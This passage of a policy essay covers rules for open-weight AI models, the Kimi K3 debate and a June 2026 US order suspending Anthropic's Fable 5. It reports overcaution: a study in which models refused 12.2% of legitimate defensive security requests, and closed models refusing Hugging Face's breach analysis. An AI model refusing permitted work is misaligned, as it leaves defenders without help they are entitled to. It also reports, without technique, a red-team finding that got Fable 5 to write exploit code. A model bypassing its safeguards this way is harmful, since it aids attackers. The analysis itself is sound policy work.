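Some models have such a narrow purpose that a law can ban the file itself. In 2025 the British government proposed making it a crime to possess or distribute AI models optimised to create sexual images of children. Police could then act against a person who made or shared such a model without first finding an image. The same approach would be much harder to apply to a general model like K3, which people use mostly for lawful work.

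### Hosts and the reaction to Kimi K3

American officials had considered restricting Chinese models before K3 appeared. In 2025 they discussed putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and issuing a security advisory against their models. They also considered using supply-chain powers and requiring American hosts to guarantee the security of Chinese models and accept liability for breaches. Officials who wanted less regulation stopped all four efforts, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

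K3 revived the debate. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), US officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and blacklisting over such copying, though the administration still supported open weights in general. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and argued that distillation was common in both countries.

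Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese companies. Schwartz, in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*, quoted an official who called the discussions about Moonshot preliminary. Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developers over distillation or broadly banned their models. The Commerce Department's main new restriction in November concerned chips.

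Trade politics probably contributed to the delay. Commerce added companies to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but added none between October 2025 and late June 2026, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reported that officials were holding back DeepSeek's listing while the US government weighed the risks to trade.

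Blacklisting might also have had less effect on hosts than the debate suggested. The Entity List restricts exports *to* a company, and running its published weights on a server in Virginia doesn't require sending it anything. Z.AI (Zhipu) has been on the list since January 2025, but American coding platforms have integrated its models. Listing Moonshot could make it harder for the company to get chips and lead cautious American companies to avoid it, but the listing alone wouldn't make hosting K3 illegal.

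Financial sanctions would be stronger because they can forbid Americans from doing business with a company. K3's licence requires large hosts to have an agreement with Moonshot. If sanctions prohibited that agreement, a large American host would have to stop offering K3 or breach the licence. Smaller hosts don't need an agreement, so the sanctions might remove K3 from the companies best able to screen requests and leave it with some of the least prepared.

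The Commerce Department could act on hosts more directly through its supply-chain programme, which it used in 2024 to ban Kaspersky's antivirus software and in 2025 to restrict Chinese technology in cars. Just Security points out that the department could name particular developers, as it did with Kaspersky, or define a category of models, as it did with car technology.

Such a ban would stop American hosts from serving the named models even to harmless customers. Requiring hosts to identify customers, filter dangerous requests and report serious misuse would preserve more of the models' benefits. These rules could apply to every capable open-weight model, including American ones, and wouldn't depend on whether Moonshot had copied Claude. The liability order that officials considered in 2025 was much less practical, because no host can guarantee that a model is secure.

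### Government buyers and other deployers

A government can easily control what it buys. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies (Arnold & Porter, *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies*, 2026). China responded with restrictions on 56 American entities.

Two proposals, neither of which was law by mid-October, would address AI models directly. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from buying or using models from certain foreign developers, along with software built on those models. A provision in the Senate's defence bill would apply a similar ban to the Pentagon and name ten companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI. Zhou reports that the ban would also cover models derived substantially from these companies' models through retraining, compression,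 merging or distillation.

The rule on derived models would prevent a contractor from renaming a copy of K3 and selling it to the army. The rule would be harder to apply to an American model trained partly on text that a Chinese model generated, because the finished weights may not reveal where the text came from. Contractors would probably need to keep records of their training data.

These bans could protect government systems from insecure code, but they would do almost nothing to stop people outside government from misusing K3. In the wider market, they would mainly lead companies that sell to the government to avoid Chinese models, even when serving other customers.

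The EU's AI Act covers some businesses that deploy open-weight models. It exempts many free and open-source AI systems, but not those used for high-risk purposes, such as choosing job applicants, or for prohibited ones. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a downloaded Qwen model must therefore follow the rules, even though the weights were free. The Act can reach companies with products and customers, but criminals who use AI for phishing won't comply with it.

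### Could the United States ban downloads?

Banning Americans from downloading certain weights would raise an unsettled free-speech question under the First Amendment. American courts have treated computer code as speech since lawsuits over encryption software in the 1990s. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

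Weights are further from ordinary speech than most code, because no person writes them line by line and hardly anyone can read them. But researchers publish weights partly to share their findings, and people use models to receive and produce text. A court that followed *Corley* would probably be more willing to uphold a narrow ban on a model shown to be able to help make pathogens than a ban on every Chinese model.

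The government's reasons could decide the case. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned, relying on the threat from the app's collection of Americans' data. A self-hosted copy of K3 need not send any data to China, so the same argument would be weak. If the government restricted K3 because of its account of Chinese history, it would be restricting speech because of its content, which courts rarely allow. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask for foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it.

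Just Security's proposed standards would measure both security flaws and agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions. Restrictions based only on the security tests would be easier to defend.

The emergency-powers statute behind many sanctions and the supply-chain programme also limits the president. It generally doesn't allow bans on importing "informational materials", and judges relied partly on that limit when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Lawyers could dispute whether model weights count as informational materials, but Congress could settle the statutory question with a new law.

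Even a constitutional ban would be hard to enforce. K3's weights fit on a single hard drive, and someone who already has them doesn't need to download anything. Police would mostly find illegal copies while investigating another crime.

### Which links are worth reaching

Hosts offer the clearest opportunity to improve the law. They need servers, customers and a way to take payment, so governments can find them. Most use of the largest open-weight models also probably passes through them. California regulates developers of frontier models but doesn't impose comparable duties on companies that only host someone else's model. Extending those duties to hosts would increase *a*, and would also lower *d* among opportunists who could use a website but not run a model themselves.

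Foreign hosts would remain a problem. Lawfare compares China's free models to the subsidised telecoms equipment that China once supplied to developing countries. Governments that depend on those models will be reluctant to impose American restrictions on the companies that host them. The United States could still make access to American customers and payment systems conditional on basic checks.

Governments should also regulate developers before they publish a model that might help cause a catastrophe, because the weights can't be retrieved afterward. European and American regulators can do this with Mistral and Meta. They can offer Moonshot and DeepSeek market access in return for safety tests, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes, but only the Chinese government can stop those companies from publishing. An agreement with the Chinese government on a few dangerous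 capabilities would therefore accomplish more than banning many Chinese companies.

Rules for model hubs are worth having if they are cheap to enforce, such as a requirement to remove models made for a clearly criminal purpose. A general ban on downloads would be expensive to enforce and legally doubtful, and it would burden researchers and ordinary businesses more than criminals, who already ignore the law.

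The law usually can't reach people who run a model privately until they try to use it against somebody. Fraud and hacking are crimes whatever model the offender uses, but police may never identify the offender. The law can more reliably reach the institutions that an attack passes through. Since October 2024, for example, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most consumers and very small businesses tricked into making a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both have a reason to stop the payment even if a self-hosted model wrote the scam message.

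## Whether rules on closed providers push users towards open models

Some opponents of provider rules think the rules can do more harm than good. They expect strict rules for closed models to drive ordinary customers and their money to open-weight competitors, and to leave defenders short of tools. In the formula for partial coverage, this added harm is *g*. The terms *d* and *e* already count misusers who switch, so *g* covers only the harm that the rules cause in other ways.

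The clearest test so far is a US order of June 2026, under which Anthropic's customers lost access to two models for 18 days while every open-weight model stayed available.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report.

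The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's licence requirement covered all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It disabled both models covered by the order for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Its other models kept working.

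Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the order did not prevent anyone from getting this particular help. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. According to S&P Global, Under Secretary Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

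On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. The filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops harmless coding requests more often and passes them to Opus 4.8. According to Noqta (2026), Lutnick warned that the controls could come back if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

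### Is access an export?

Under American export law, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. Commerce's order appeared to treat letting a foreigner use Claude as such a release.

Lutnick cited two powers. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a company it needs a licence because an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

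Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that either power extends that far. A customer sends a prompt and gets a reply, but never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress is also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if the department already had it.

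The export rules exclude the version of a program that a computer runs from deemed exports, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. This similar case weakens an argument the government could make, that access to Claude gives away part of the technology because a foreign laboratory can copy some of its abilities through distillation.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the order was legal. The order was very one-sided, since it didn't cover open-weight models such as Kimi K2.7.

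### What customers did next

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post about the ban, compiled weekly shares of the tokens that customers sent to models through OpenRouter. The table groups its figures, and the Z.AI row apparently leaves out an older model, GLM-5.1, which had nearly 2% of the total before the order.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
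| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.AI | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| Others | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Much of the growth of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 probably came from customers who already used Chinese models, although the post concludes that it took Anthropic's customers. After the week of the order, Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points, while the four other Chinese developers lost 8.5. The three American companies together fell from 32.3% to 29.4%, so even if open-weight models gained all of that, the net shift was about 3% of OpenRouter's tokens.

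Anthropic's traffic didn't fall much either. Its models received about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before Fable 5 came out, 6 trillion in the week of the launch and the order, and 5.6 trillion in the last week of June.

The daily figures are also evidence against a rush to Z.AI. GLM-5.1 had been receiving about 63 billion tokens a day. On the Saturday, Sunday and Monday after the order, it received 42, 36 and 50 billion. Traffic jumped only on Tuesday 16 June, when Z.AI announced GLM-5.2. Customers who wanted to leave Anthropic may have been waiting for something better than GLM-5.1, but the launch of a strong new model is enough to explain the jump without the Commerce Department's order.

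This was a weak test in one respect, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Few companies could have come to depend on it, and they could switch to Opus 4.8 without changing supplier. A longer ban on a model that businesses had used for a year might have pushed many more of them towards open models.

### Price as the simpler explanation

American companies were moving to Chinese models long before June. On OpenRouter, those models received 4.5% of American companies' tokens in the first half of 2025. From 8 February 2026, their share was above 30% every week and reached as high as 46%, according to CNBC figures that Quartz (2026) reported in July. By mid-July the share had reached a record 58%, according to Fortune (2026).

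Much of the increase from 46% to 58% seems to have come after Fable 5 was back, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in the same month, so the increase may not be a delayed reaction to the order. The figures are also uncertain. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* cites an estimate of 63% for the first week of July, which is hard to reconcile with the peak CNBC reported.

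Price explains the trend better than regulation does. An OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said this saved millions (The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*). In June, several American AI companies were replacing flat subscriptions with per-token charges. DigitalToday reports that Amazon, Walmart, Uber and others responded by capping their use of AI or steering people towards cheaper models.

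The saving can be smaller than the difference in price per token. According to the blog post, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens, compared with 16,000 for GPT-5.5. At a price per token 80% lower, GLM-5.2 would still cost about half as much for the same work, which is enough to attract a company with a large bill.

OpenRouter could separate the two causes by comparing customers who used Fable 5 heavily in its first three days with similar customers who didn't. If the heavy users moved to open-weight models faster in the following month, the order would be the likely reason. Nobody has published such a comparison.

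### Lost visibility

When a business moves from Claude to a model on its own servers, Anthropic no longer monitors its use. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that the business then has to do its own logging, monitoring and access control. A large bank may do this well, but a firm of ten people may never look at the logs.

Monitoring can itself give customers a reason to leave. Anthropic adopted a policy of keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards, and acknowledged that this caused real problems with customers.

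Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that many customers who choose Chinese open-weight models use paid hosts, partly to keep their data in the United States. API-level controls can still apply to those customers. Ordinary business use also causes little harm, so even if many such customers switched, they would add little to *g*.

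### Money and talent for open developers

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the order taught foreign customers not to depend on American AI. Within days, Z.AI was promoting GLM-5.2 as a model without borders, Rio de Janeiro's city government had published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana was advertising "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

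These developers must have been working on their models well before 12 June. The order gave them a selling point, but judging its effect requires knowing whether they now have more money to build the next models.

Z.AI raised about $4 billion in a Hong Kong share sale in early July, according to Soni and Singh of Reuters. The order may have helped, but the company's shares had been trading since January and became nearly nine times as valuable, so investors had other reasons for interest. The extra sales were small by comparison. By late June, GLM models were processing about 330 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, that would bring in about $120 million a year, part of which would go to other companies that host the model.

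There is even less evidence on talent. Graylin and Rosenwasser name nobody who left to work on open-weight models. They note that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American laboratories are foreign-born, but they overstate the order's reach when they say it locked most of the laboratories' engineers out of their own models. The order didn't cover citizens or lawful permanent residents, wherever they were born. Some of Anthropic's staff were covered for two weeks, until Commerce exempted them on 26 June.

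If the order gave open developers a large boost, their models' lag behind the frontier should eventually shrink. AISI's tests in December suggested that the lag in hacking was still four to seven months, although developers may not yet have had time to turn money raised in July into better models.

### Defenders who are refused

The evidence is strongest for the third route. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the June order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that the order took the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. One executive who opposed the order told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not".

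This argument holds for the help that Amazon's researchers obtained, if Kimi K2.7 could also provide it. It is much less convincing for Mythos 5's full abilities, which no open-weight model matched in June. The order kept those abilities from defenders, but also from any attacker who might have bypassed the safeguards or stolen a trusted partner's account.

Everyday refusals may matter more than a rare order. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to be useful as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with its safeguards intact, refused 6.6%.

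The models were most likely to refuse some of the most useful work, including 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. Words like "exploit" and "payload" raised the refusal rate from 11.2% to 30.5%. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students explained that they were authorised defenders, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers removed the explanations from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned that attackers often make the same claim.

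All three models date from 2024. A student can usually rephrase a question and try again, though an automated agent in the middle of an attack may not be able to. But the problem hasn't gone away, since Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless.

Refusals by closed models push some defenders towards open-weight models. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions by AI agents to analyse after its break-in, and closed models refused to help. It used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead and finished in hours what would usually take days. It advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, and SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, now also recommends a local model for investigations.

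Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but it said the case was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI responded by adding the company to its trusted-access programme. Programmes like this reduce the harm only if defenders join before an attack, because they won't want to apply while an intruder is inside the network.

### Rules that might keep customers

Safety rules could also make closed services more attractive. A hospital choosing a supplier may prefer one that outsiders have tested and that must report serious incidents, particularly if it would otherwise have to build its own monitoring. The rules would then keep some customers on services where API-level controls apply, and the rules' effect on visibility would lower *g*.

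Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Chinese developers must pass a security assessment and register a public-facing model before they launch it. Developers had completed both steps for more than 700 models by the end of 2025, and Chinese AI kept improving and spreading. This shows that a review before release needn't cripple an industry, but not that customers chose the models because of the review. Low prices probably mattered more.

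A predictable review also differs a great deal from the June order that removed Fable 5. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but objected that this order came without a transparent process or clear technical grounds. Customers can plan around a test that every new model has to pass, but not around a letter that arrives on a Friday afternoon and removes a model the same evening. Laws such as California's SB 53 don't take anything away from customers, so the June order is poor evidence that such laws drive them away.

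### How large the added harm could be

Nobody has measured *g*, but the route through defenders is clear enough for a rough calculation. Let *v* be the harm that AI-assisted defence prevents, as a fraction of the total expected harm before the rules. Let *r* be the share of that help the rules remove, and *s* the share of the lost help that defenders recover by using another model. Then

$$g = v \times r \times (1-s)$$

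Suppose *v* is 0.5, a deliberately high value. If rules made models refuse 12% of defensive work, about the rate in the student competition, and defenders recovered 60% of the lost help elsewhere, *g* would be 2.4%. In the earlier example where half of the misusers switched to a weaker model, the rules would still reduce harm by about 27%, down from 29%. In the example where nearly all of them switched to a good substitute, the reduction would fall from 6% to under 4%. Companies chose many of today's refusals themselves, so an estimate of a law's effect should count only the refusals the law adds.

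A complete loss of access (*r* = 1) is much worse. With the other values unchanged, *g* would be 20%, enough to turn that 6% reduction into a large increase in harm. If the loss lasted 18 days, *g* would average about 1% over a year. The June order probably had a smaller effect than that, because defenders still had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The other two routes are harder to quantify, but nothing in the June data suggests that they were large. For rules that require testing, disclosure or incident reports, *g* is probably close to zero, because they don't require providers to refuse any users. For filters on hacking requests, a value of up to about 3% seems reasonable if defenders can get trusted access quickly, but it could be several times higher if they can't. For filters on fraud requests, it should be lower, because a bank checking a suspicious payment rarely needs help that a filter would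 block.

Better open-weight models reduce this harm, because defenders can switch too. If defenders recovered 90% of the lost help instead of 60%, *g* in the first example would fall from 2.4% to 0.6%. But attackers could use the same models, so *e* would probably rise.
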